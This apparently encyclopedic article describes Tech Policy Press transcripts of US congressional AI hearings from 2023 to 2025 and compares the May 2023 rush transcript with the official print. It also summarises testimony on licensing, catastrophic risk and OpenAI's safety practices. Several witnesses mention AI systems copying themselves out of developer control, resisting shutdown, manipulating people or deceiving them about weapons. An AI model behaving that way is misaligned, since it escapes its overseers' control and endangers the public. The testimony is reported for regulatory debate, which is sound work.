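# Tech Policy Press transcripts of congressional AI hearings, 2023–2025

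## What Tech Policy Press published and how it compares with the official record

Since 2023, committees of the United States Congress have called AI executives, scientists and former employees of AI companies to testify at public hearings. The government publishes edited transcripts of these hearings, often many months later. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit online publication on technology and democracy, also publishes transcripts. It covered at least nine AI hearings held between May 2023 and May 2025, and published nearly all of the transcripts within two days. These transcripts contain mistakes, and comparing the one from the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, with the official version shows what kind.

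### The publisher and its transcripts

Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded Tech Policy Press, which began in Texas under the name Protego Press. Their own contributions and small donations from individuals covered most of the early costs. Hendrix is chief executive and editor, and Jones chairs the board. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) profile *Justin Hendrix*, he previously ran the NYC Media Lab and before that spent over a decade at *The Economist*, where his posts included vice president for business development.

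Tech Policy Press has received foundation money since 2022. In 2025 it received grants from Reset.tech, the Omidyar Network and the MacArthur, Knight and Ford foundations, and a charitable donation from the search company DuckDuckGo. It states that donors have no say over what it publishes. Its stated aim is to advance "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy", and it lists the concentration of power among its main concerns.

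That outlook could affect which hearings the staff choose to cover, and it affects the introductions they write. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, introduced a Senate hearing by saying that company heads had urged a "hands-off approach" and that some had changed their stance. Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that Republicans had "bashed" Europe's AI law at a House hearing held two weeks later. These descriptions may be fair, but they are journalism, and the hearing record starts below them.

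The nine hearings are these:

- **16 May 2023**, Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published the text the same day.
- **25 July 2023**, the same subcommittee, with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, took four days.
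- **12 September 2023**, the same subcommittee, with William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, had it out the next day.
- **4 June 2024**, Joint Economic Committee, on AI, economic growth and better government. Miller (2024), in *Transcript*, published two days later.
- **11 July 2024**, Senate Commerce Committee, on privacy and AI. Miller (2024), in *Transcript*, published the next day.
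- **17 September 2024**, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee again, with four witnesses including Helen Toner of Georgetown University and William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, published the next day.
- **9 April 2025**, House Energy and Commerce Committee, on energy for AI, with witnesses including Eric Schmidt of the Special Competitive Studies Project and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. Iyer (2025), in *Transcript*, published two days later.
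- **8 May 2025**, Senate Commerce Committee, with Altman, Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the computing company CoreWeave. Lima-Strong published the next day.
- **21 May 2025**, House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, on AI regulation and American leadership. Hendrix published the same day.

There may well be others besides these nine. Hendrix has the byline on four of them, more than anyone else. The series has continued past 2025. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026) covers a House hearing on 14 January 2026 with Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

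Hendrix labeled the May 2023 text a rush transcript, meaning one published within hours, before it has been fully checked against the recording, and he told readers to confirm quotes against the video. By July he was labeling his transcripts "lightly edited". The January 2026 page has the same label, with a request to consult the official audio before quoting. Several later pages also link to the witnesses' written testimony, which the first did not.

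### How a hearing works

A committee chooses a subject and invites witnesses. The chair speaks first, then the ranking member (the senior member of the other party), and sometimes the leaders of the full committee. At the January 2026 hearing, four House members each had five minutes before Kratsios spoke.

Witnesses before the Senate Judiciary Committee then stand and take an oath to tell the truth, so anyone who knowingly lies can be charged with perjury. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May 2023 hearing, described this as the committee's custom. Other committees do not administer the oath. At the January 2026 House hearing, for example, the chair introduced Kratsios and gave him the floor.

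Each witness reads a short opening statement and files a longer one, known as written testimony, with the committee. Altman's opening statement in May 2023, for example, fills less than two printed pages, while his written testimony fills thirteen. He listed several areas covered in the written testimony in a single spoken sentence, including safety requirements for the most powerful models and global coordination.

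Senators then ask questions in timed rounds, with seven minutes per senator that day. Senator Lindsey Graham gave Altman one minute to explain how AI might change warfare. Senator Chris Coons interrupted an answer about safety testing because he had two and a half minutes left and wanted to ask about something else. Many answers stop mid-sentence because of the time limit, so a short answer is not necessarily evasive.

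Material can be added to the official record after a hearing ends. Blumenthal left the record open for a week so that witnesses and outsiders could submit documents. Members can also send questions for the record, which witnesses answer in writing, even if they did not attend. Senator Thom Tillis does not appear on the attendance list for 16 May 2023, but he sent questions to Altman and got answers.

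Answers to written questions may also include information that witnesses promised at a hearing but didn't provide there. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman to send him details of the safety tests he had proposed, and Altman agreed. Kennedy is among the four senators whose written questions Altman answered. Senator Marsha Blackburn told Altman to get back to her about SoundExchange, which collects royalties for musicians. She submitted no written question, so any reply probably went to her office and didn't enter the public record.

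### What the official print adds

The official print is the edited hearing record issued by the US Government Publishing Office. For the May 2023 hearing, it is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), S. Hrg. 118-037. Based on its 2024 date, it appeared at least seven months after Hendrix's same-day transcript.

The official record is also very long. Its contents list runs past page 1,480, although the hearing itself, which lasted just under three hours, ends by page 56. A single report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, takes up more than 1,200 of the remaining pages. Most researchers will want the much shorter sections containing the three written statements, the senators' later questions and the answers. The answers fill about eighty pages, some sixty of which are a single attachment to Altman's replies. Blumenthal also submitted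 letters from interested outsiders, including the AI company Stability AI, the trade group Chamber of Progress and a member of the union for workers at Google's parent company.

None of this is in the rush transcript. The plain-text version of the print on the government's website also omits it, breaking off where the appendix should begin, so readers have to open the PDF for the answers.

The Senate Judiciary Committee has printed the later hearings in the same form. *Oversight of A.I.* for July 2023 is S. Hrg. 118-108, and *Oversight of A.I.* on legislating, from that September, is S. Hrg. 118-154. Written testimony is available separately and sooner. The committee's web page for the July hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), links to each witness's statement and to the printed record. For the May hearing, Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) has Altman's written testimony and another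 free transcript. The official text sometimes comes out faster. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), the print of the April 2025 hearing, came out within the year.

### The two texts of 16 May 2023

Most of the differences between the two texts are trivial. The official editors turned "gonna" into "going to", cut many stammered repetitions, finished off some sentences and spelled the names properly. (Hendrix's version turns Altman into "Mr. Almond" at one point and moves Senator Coons from Delaware to Connecticut.) Some differences change the meaning:

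| Rush transcript | Official print | Speaker and subject |
|---|---|---|
| "sell the exfiltrate" | "self-exfiltrate" | Altman, on testing whether a model can copy itself out of its developer's control |
| "accountability, reliability" | "accountability or liability" | Blumenthal, on what the law should demand of AI companies |
| "order canvas history" | "order chemistry" | Marcus, on what AI systems with internet access might buy |
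| uses outlawed in "the UK" | uses outlawed in "the EU" | Montgomery, on the European Union's AI Act |
| "Philanthropic is backed by Google" | "Anthropic is backed by Google" | Senator Cory Booker, on the power of a few companies |
| "posing development" | "pausing development" | Montgomery, on a proposed six-month halt |

These errors all sound like the words they replaced, which suggests that speech-recognition software produced the first draft, though Hendrix did not say how he made it. Nonsensical errors, such as Marcus worrying about canvas history, do little harm because readers won't believe them. Plausible errors are worse because readers may not notice them. "Reliability" makes sense in a speech about AI, and only the next sentence, in which Blumenthal said that companies should be "held liable", reveals the mistake. A reader could also wrongly conclude that Britain had outlawed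 certain uses of AI.

The rush transcript also attributes some words to the wrong speaker. The most important case concerns GPT-5, the model OpenAI was expected to build next. Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman whether he would pause development for six months, as an open letter had proposed. Altman replied under oath that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. People had reason to quote this answer, but the rush transcript puts it under Hawley's name, along with the rest of an exchange that the official print divides into nine turns.

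Readers following the argument can work out who is speaking, but they may not find the passage by searching the page. It isn't labeled with Altman's name, and the software transcribed "GPT-5" as "g PT five". A search for "GPT-5" instead finds Marcus, about a minute earlier, explaining what the open letter was about.

The rush transcript also has an error at the end of the exchange. Altman said that OpenAI saw nothing that would make it too dangerous to train the next model, "let alone the deployment". As Hawley began to turn to Montgomery, Altman added, "But that may happen." The rush transcript omits that sentence and seems to merge part of it into the one before, which ends "let alone the deployment would happen". Altman had already said that he expected OpenAI would need to pause some day, so the idea still appears elsewhere, but anyone quoting only his last words on the subject from the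 rush transcript would make him sound more confident than he was.

The rush transcript attributes a witness's words to a senator at least three more times. When Hawley proposed letting people sue AI companies, Altman asked whether they could not do so already, but the transcript attributes the question to Hawley. When Senator Dick Durbin said he was unhappy with how online platforms had turned out, Altman replied "Me, either", which the transcript includes in Durbin's remarks. Montgomery, the only witness against creating a new agency, said that companies must answer for harm "agency or no agency". The transcript attributes the first part of that statement to Senator Peter Welch, as "No agency or no waiver here."

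Interruptions are also missing. Kennedy interrupted Montgomery with "Governance by whom?", "Which rules?" and "Such as?", and without those questions her answer seems smoother than it was.

### Where the official print is not the last word

The official print is the better version to cite, but its editors also made mistakes and tidied the text. In the print, Senator Alex Padilla reminds Montgomery of her testimony that "AI is not you". The rush transcript has "AI is not new", which is what she had said. The print also replaces the words of the oath with a bracketed note, whereas Hendrix's text gives them in full.

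In other places the two texts differ and either could be right. Asked about advertising, Altman says "we don't have an ad-based business model" in the print, but "we wouldn't have" one in the rush transcript. The first describes OpenAI in May 2023, and the second sounds closer to a statement of intent. When Booker later asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertisements, Altman answered in both texts that he "wouldn't say never". Blumenthal suggested to Montgomery that a duty of care would fit with a right to sue. She replied "No, that's exactly right" in the rush transcript and "Yes, that's exactly right" in the print. People sometimes say "no" when they agree, so an editor may have cleaned up her reply, or the software may have transcribed it wrongly. Only the video, which Hendrix advised readers to check, can settle such cases.

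At least one saved copy of the web page has blanks where the official print has one-word answers. It omits Altman's "Sure", when Graham asked whether AI could let a drone pick its own target, and Marcus's "Absolutely", when Graham asked whether he agreed on the need for an agency. Software can drop very short lines when it stores a page, so the gaps may not come from Tech Policy Press. Readers can check the live page for the missing answers.

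The later transcripts read much more cleanly, but the summaries above them need checking too. In a January 2026 list of key moments, Lima-Strong quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren as saying "this is socialism on the part of socialism", but the transcript on the same page has "on the part of the Trump administration". The list also refers to "consensual" sexual images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, although Lofgren said "nonconsensual".

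### Use of the transcripts, and the forums that had none

There is only a little evidence that people use the transcripts. A Czech library catalogue lists Tech Policy Press's *Transcript* (2024), the text of the September 2024 hearing, as a newspaper article and links to the full text. An ethics blog reposted the opening of Miller's *Transcript* (2023) the day after it appeared. Researchers can therefore find the texts through ordinary channels, but it is unknown how many quote them, or how many check the video before quoting.

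The value of the transcripts is clearer from what Congress did without them. On 13 September 2023, the day after the third hearing on the list, Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held the first of his AI Insight Forums, a series of closed-door meetings that autumn at which senators heard from executives, investors, researchers and union officials. Schumer's office did publish participants' submissions in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, including statements from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation.

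Such statements are roughly equivalent to written testimony, but the public has no transcript of the discussion. The May 2023 hearing suggests what readers may be missing. In her opening statement, Montgomery asked for precision regulation, IBM's term for regulating particular uses of AI according to their risk, and did not mention a new agency. She said she did not think one was needed only after Graham asked her several blunt questions. Andreessen may have faced equally blunt questions at the second forum, but only his statement is public.

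## The 2023 Senate hearings on whether to license AI models

The hearing of 16 May 2023 opened with an AI-generated recording of Senator Blumenthal's voice warning of "what happens when technology outpaces regulation". Blumenthal then explained that software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the voice, and that ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. He found the result impressive, but asked what would have happened if the voice had called for Ukraine to surrender.

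Senators of both parties repeatedly compared AI with social media, which they thought Congress had failed to regulate in time. Much of their regret concerned Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Senator Durbin said the government had decided to get out of the way of a new industry, and that the results included child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. Altman shared the regret but thought the comparison could mislead. He said people use ChatGPT on their own to produce text, and false text does its damage once it spreads elsewhere.

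Nobody on the panel argued against regulation. Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". The panelists disagreed about what the rules should cover and who should enforce them.

### Three answers to Senator Kennedy

Senator Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms, in plain English, that they would make as "queen or king for a day". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official print, they answered as follows:

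- **Altman** wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take a license away. He also wanted tests for dangerous capabilities that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent auditors would check the results.
- **Marcus** wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for medicines. An agency would keep watching products after release and could recall them. He also asked for public money for research on making AI trustworthy.
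- **Montgomery** wanted companies to disclose what data they train on and how their models perform, and to assess the impact of risky systems. Congress should define the riskiest uses and write the strictest rules for those. She pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which was to ban some uses outright.

Altman and Marcus wanted to regulate the model itself, while Montgomery wanted to regulate what people do with it. Senator Hirono doubted that rules about uses would be enough, because the same tool can write a joke or help commit election fraud.

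Hirono was also skeptical of licensing. She pointed out that labeling AI-generated images, as Altman had suggested, doesn't take "an entire licensing scheme". Altman agreed and said licensing was meant for what would come later, "as we head towards artificial general intelligence", or AI roughly as capable as a human across most tasks. His proposal would therefore have changed little about the products on sale in 2023. Montgomery's rules, which Congress could have adopted alongside licensing, would have applied at once to a bank or an employer using AI to make decisions about people.

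### Who would enforce the rules

Senator Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license from a regulator. Altman and Marcus agreed that AI needed an agency. Montgomery said "I don't think so", though she accepted that some AI tools might need a license. Graham told her he could not understand how anyone could oppose an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever".

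She explained her reason later, when Senator Coons questioned her. Existing regulators had said that they could already act in their own fields, and she did not want to delay action on present risks. Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Senator Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble, specialized agency, she answered, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." Quoted alone, her exchange with Graham makes IBM sound more opposed to an agency than it was by the end of the morning.

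Senator Ossoff asked Altman which models a licensing law should cover. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power used to train a model. That threshold would have to change over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, which is harder to write into law but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named a model that can influence a person's behavior or beliefs and one that could help create new biological agents.

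The first example is very broad. Altman had already told Senator Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns. A law that used this test might have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, even though he told Hirono that licensing was not for current systems.

Altman's written statements were more cautious than his spoken ones. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is a much lighter burden, since a developer would only have to tell the government about a model, not get permission to release it. In *Questions for the Record*, his answers of 22 June to senators' follow-up questions, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing together, but only for future models likely to be more capable than those already shown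 to be safe. License holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt strong security. He left open how to define the models covered and how to spare smaller firms. He did not mention the new agency in these answers, though it was the first thing he had proposed to Kennedy.

Kennedy also asked in writing for a specific list of tests that a model has to pass before OpenAI releases it. Altman had asked Congress to require pass-or-fail tests, but he did not provide a list. He described a process that the company was "constantly refining", in which a safety board reviews models that are much more capable than earlier ones. Sometimes OpenAI set a numerical target, such as how often a model must refuse a certain kind of request. At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point.

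### Captured agencies and the right to sue

Senator Welch, who favored an agency, asked what could go wrong with one. Altman worried that an agency could slow American companies down while China caught up, or impose costs that would be too high for a startup but not for OpenAI. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator and the rules look strict but achieve little except to "keep out the little players".

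This was an awkward point for a licensing plan from one of the biggest AI companies. Altman said several times that the rules should weigh most heavily on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. But he also told Booker that having few leading developers had an advantage, because the government would have fewer companies to watch.

Blumenthal was more worried about expertise. He said Congress could create ten agencies, but unless it gave them enough money and scientists, the companies would "run circles around them".

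Hawley thought that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed instead that Congress create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the company, including through class actions. Altman asked whether people couldn't sue already. Hawley said that no federal law guaranteed that right.

Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade or more and would mostly make lawyers rich. He said existing law also had gaps, such as having no good way to deal with a foreign government that produces billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley asked if he really thought the courts were slower than Congress, and argued that the threat of a lawsuit changes behavior long before any verdict. Both had a point, since lawsuits work best when someone can show that a product harmed them, and much worse when a harm is spread thinly over millions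 of people or has not happened yet.

In his written answers, Altman said that developers, companies building on their models, and users should share liability according to what each controls. He warned that very strict liability would lead companies to restrict what their models can do. Hawley and Blumenthal kept promoting the idea of lawsuits, and by late July had introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection.

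### The six-month pause

Hawley also asked about an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that had called for a six-month pause in AI development. Marcus, who had also signed it, corrected Hawley's description, saying the letter called for a pause only on building systems like GPT-5, not on all AI research. He said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted a pause on releasing new systems to something like 100 million people until someone outside the company had reviewed them.

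Altman would not endorse a six-month pause. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it, and had so far found nothing that would make it stop training new models. He thought companies should stop when safety standards require it, and that pausing for a fixed period would achieve little. He was not sure what companies would do after that, or whether they would pause again.

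By the end of the hearing, nobody was defending the pause as the letter had proposed it. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Blumenthal said that America's adversaries would not wait, and Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus agreed with Booker and explained that he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problem.

### Three of Altman's statements and later events

Altman was under oath, and three of his statements concerned matters that outsiders could later check.

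Sam Altman testified that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. On 13 November 2023, three days before the six months were up, the Financial Times reported that he had said the company was working on GPT-5. That work could have been planning or data collection, so the report does not show that training had begun. OpenAI announced on 28 May 2024 that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", without naming the model, and released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. These dates are consistent with his testimony.

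**Equity.** Kennedy asked Altman if he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." This answer was incomplete. In a description of its structure published in June 2023, OpenAI wrote that he held no equity directly but had an indirect interest through a small investment made by a fund of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run.

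When Booker asked about ads, Altman did not rule them out but said he liked charging for subscriptions. A month later, in reply to Durbin's question about children's mental health, he wrote, "We do not sell ads". At Harvard in May 2024 he called advertising a "last resort". On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would start testing ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free version and cheapest subscription.

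His spoken answer had not ruled this out. But he had told Ossoff that OpenAI, unlike social media companies, did not try to keep people using its product, partly because it had no advertising. That reason is now weaker, although OpenAI said it would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18.

### From present harms to catastrophic ones

Most of the May hearing concerned harms already visible or expected soon, such as election misinformation, lost jobs and unpaid musicians. But Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in reply. Marcus pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", without saying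 how. Marcus put artificial general intelligence perhaps 50 years away.

The same subcommittee met again on 25 July, four days after the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies. Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". In his opening remarks he spoke of engineered viruses, human extinction and machines that resist being turned off. He also said the country needed a regulatory agency that would research countermeasures as well as write rules.

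The three witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They agreed that the dangers were serious, but each was most concerned about a different one.

Amodei focused on biological weapons. He said that some steps in making them require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, which helps prevent attacks. Anthropic and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying the problem and found that AI tools could already fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could fill in all of them, allowing many more people to carry out large attacks.

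He based the forecast on what he called "a straightforward extrapolation" from existing systems, and gave no figures from the study in his spoken testimony. He acknowledged that the science of testing models was at an early stage. He said a company could run a test in good faith and later learn that it had missed the danger.

Bengio and Russell spent more time on loss of control. Russell worried about AI that pursues a badly chosen goal. Social media algorithms, for example, were meant to maximize clicks, and he said they learned to do so by manipulating people and polarizing societies. He thought language models could be worse in one respect, because developers don't know what goals their models have. The models learn by imitating humans and, he said, "probably absorb all-too-human goals in the process".

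Bengio said he and other leading researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could be a few years to a few decades away. He said five years would be too short to prepare. He estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI less likely "by maybe a factor of 100", though he did not explain the calculation.

Blumenthal blurred these timescales and claimed a consensus that his witnesses had not expressed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's print, he said, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away" from superhuman AI, but "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for biological misuse, and he expected truly autonomous models somewhat later. Bengio answered that superhuman AI could still be "a couple of decades" away. Russell had said only that many researchers saw human-level AI on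 the horizon, and that language models were one piece of the puzzle.

### What the July witnesses proposed

Bengio and Russell supported licensing. Amodei did not ask for it by name, but he wanted every new, more powerful model to pass safety tests before release, including some run by outsiders and by national security experts in government. He also wanted more money for research on testing, and tighter control over advanced chips and the security of the models. He was "very agnostic" about whether a new agency or an existing one should be in charge, as long as it happened quickly.

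Russell's main addition was mandatory recall. If a system broke certain rules, for example by copying itself, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons, its developer would have to withdraw it until it could show that this would never happen again. The recall rule partly answered Blumenthal's worry in May about agencies without enough scientists. Russell estimated that about $10 billion a month was going into startups trying to build human-level AI, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, so no agency could match the industry's resources. But a company that might lose its product would have a strong reason to spend its own money to understand it.

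Bengio wanted the world to spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable. Because some people would ignore any rules, he also proposed that several secure nonprofit laboratories in allied countries develop defenses against rogue AI. Spreading the work among them would offer some protection if one of the governments stopped being democratic.

The July witnesses also took a harder line on open models, which anyone can download and modify. In May, Altman had wanted to protect open-source developers from heavy regulation. Bengio suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more large open models. Amodei thought the open models released so far posed limited risks, but said the trend was "going down a very dangerous path", since a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once others have copies. Russell compared releasing such a model to selling enriched uranium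 in supermarkets, and said the seller should bear some of the liability.

Present harms still took up much of the afternoon. Blumenthal first asked about the 2024 election, and Senator Klobuchar asked about scammers who imitate a grandchild's voice. Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. He also raised a newspaper report that Kenyan contractors earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to help filter violent and sexual material for ChatGPT.

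Near the end, Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do right away. Russell wanted an agency and the power to remove dangerous systems from the market, and Bengio wanted heavy investment in safety. Amodei asked again for mandatory testing and said Congress should aim to have restraints in place for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law that included licensing and an independent oversight body.

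## The September 2024 hearing with people who had worked inside AI companies

On 17 September 2024 the same Senate subcommittee heard from four people who had worked on AI at OpenAI, Google and Meta or helped to oversee it. Senator Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, called it the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress. In Hendrix's transcript, Hawley explains the choice of witnesses in his opening remarks. He says that the executives who testified earlier "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", and he thought the new witnesses had less reason to paint a rosy picture.

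- **Helen Toner**, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to November 2023.
- **William Saunders** spent three years at OpenAI studying how people can understand and control AI systems. He resigned in February 2024.
- **Margaret Mitchell** started Google's Ethical AI team. By 2024 she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though she testified in a personal capacity.
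- **David Evan Harris** worked on Facebook's and Meta's Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams from 2018 to 2023. He then advised a Californian campaign group on technology and democracy.

Some of the witnesses had clashed with the companies they had worked for. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left OpenAI's board when he returned. Google fired Mitchell in 2021, accusing her of breaking its code of conduct and security rules. Blumenthal said all four witnesses had left over safety concerns, which describes Saunders better than Mitchell.

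### Toner and Saunders on OpenAI

Toner said that insiders and the public differ most over artificial general intelligence. Outsiders tend to treat it as science fiction or marketing, while AI companies pursue it as "an entirely serious goal". Many people at these companies expect to reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some in one to three. Many of them also believe it could, at worst, cause human extinction.

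Not everyone in the industry agreed. A year earlier, William Dally of Nvidia had told the subcommittee that uncontrollable AGI "is science fiction, not reality", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's print. But Nvidia sells chips to the companies Toner was describing. She named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic aloud, and *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) added Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI.

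Companies often say it is too early to regulate because the science of AI safety is immature. Toner thought this was a reason to act, since the same companies keep releasing more capable systems. She proposed six measures, which her written testimony explains in more detail:

1. Developers of high-stakes systems should have to disclose information about their training data, safety tests, internal use of models and real-world incidents.
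2. The government should fund research on measuring AI and making it safe.
3. Independent auditors should check companies' claims, perhaps with licenses from a federal authority.
4. Employees who raise safety concerns should have stronger legal protection.
5. Federal agencies should hire more technical experts, and hire them faster.
6. Congress should clarify who is liable when AI causes harm.

Toner said these steps would "in no way impede further innovation". That is probably too strong, since audits and disclosure take time and money. But she also gave an example of regulation that helped. When banks had to bear the cost of credit card fraud, they developed better card security. (*How to Conduct AI Oversight*, on Princeton's CITP blog, written by someone who attended, credits this example to Harris. The transcript has Toner saying it.)

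She also rejected the argument that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. She said that China already regulated its AI companies heavily and faced economic trouble and a shortage of advanced chips.

Blumenthal asked about her written testimony that serving on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She gave two examples, both already public. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, although staff worried that the company could not do all the safety work it had promised. The transcript calls this model "4.0", which readers could easily mistake for GPT-4.

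Hawley then read out one of Altman's 2023 assurances, that OpenAI tests every new system extensively before release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said the company's work could accurately be described that way, but her concern was how much testing is enough and who decides. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast the company's research progressed, and that she had "serious concerns" if its most aggressive predictions were right. Her testimony therefore doesn't show that Altman misled the Senate, though Hawley also quoted her earlier statement that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes.

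Saunders was more alarmed. He thought someone could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years, and pointed to o1, a model OpenAI had announced five days earlier. He said it had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal.

This left out how many submissions the model was allowed. According to OpenAI's own announcement, a version of o1 trained further for programming ranked in the 49th percentile under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, and passed the gold threshold only when allowed 10,000. But Saunders was right about the direction of progress, and an OpenAI system reached gold under the normal limit in August 2025.

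At the end of the hearing, he put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more. For comparison, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Saunders also made three complaints about how OpenAI worked:

- **Testing.** He said OpenAI had pioneered some tests for dangerous capabilities but had repeatedly put speed before rigor. It would promise customers a release date, and the date would then determine how much safety work was possible.
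- **Security.** He said that for long periods hundreds of employees could have stolen the company's most advanced models. The company was reluctant to adopt protections that might slow its researchers down.
- **Control of future systems.** OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI that is smarter than its supervisors. The team no longer existed. Saunders said its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

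*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) differs only slightly from his speech at the hearing. He wrote that OpenAI "prioritized deployment over rigor", and added the word "speed" when he spoke. He wrote that AGI could cause "the risk of catastrophic harm", but the transcript has only "catastrophic harm". He also wrote that both the public and scientists should help decide how to handle such risks, but mentioned only the public when he spoke.

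### Mitchell and Harris on what companies reward

In *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee*, Mitchell (2024) traced her concerns to a 2015 experiment in which she showed an AI system photographs of a huge oil depot explosion that had wounded dozens of people. The system commented on how great the scene was, because its training data was mostly cheerful. She concluded that developers were paying too little attention to what their data contained.

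She told the senators that the industry had gaps in four areas: research on how training data affects a model's behavior, rigorous measurement of data and models, considering harms before building a system, and transparency throughout the system's life. She compared training a model to baking a cake without knowing what the ingredients do. To fill these gaps, she wanted federal research funding and rules requiring companies to document their work. She preferred rules about what companies must demonstrate, such as fair results for different groups of people, and worried that rules about how to build models could backfire.

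In her written testimony, Mitchell argued that better knowledge of training data would help with catastrophic risks as well as present harms. For example, she wrote that a model is most likely to deceive people about activating weapons if its data contains similar scenarios. But she acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether models can do things unlike anything in their data. If they can, checking the data would not be enough.

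Mitchell and Harris agreed that safety work is bad for a career. Harris recalled someone at Facebook saying they would never join a team like his, because its only achievement would be that something did not happen. Mitchell said, "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". Google rewarded launches, so she and her colleagues created model cards, which they could launch. These documents explain what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. This testimony and Saunders's account of release dates are some of the most useful evidence from the hearing, because people from three companies described much the same incentives.

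Harris argued that competition also undermines self-regulation. In 2018 Facebook reduced the number of viral videos it showed and lost the audience to TikTok. He said that people at two or more of the biggest tech companies compare regulators to a bear that eats the slowest runner, so a company only needs to be a little better than its worst competitor.

He also warned about lobbyists, whom he had seen persuade California legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute, which made the rules voluntary. *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (Harris, 2024) quotes ten chief executives as evidence that AI companies themselves wanted regulation. Some of the quotations are weak evidence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said only that Congress should "engage with AI", and IBM's chief executive supported regulation "as long as it is light touch".

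Harris had helped write two California bills against election deepfakes and offered them as a model for federal law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on the day of the hearing. A federal judge struck them down in August 2025, one because it conflicted with Section 230 and the other because it restricted free speech.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

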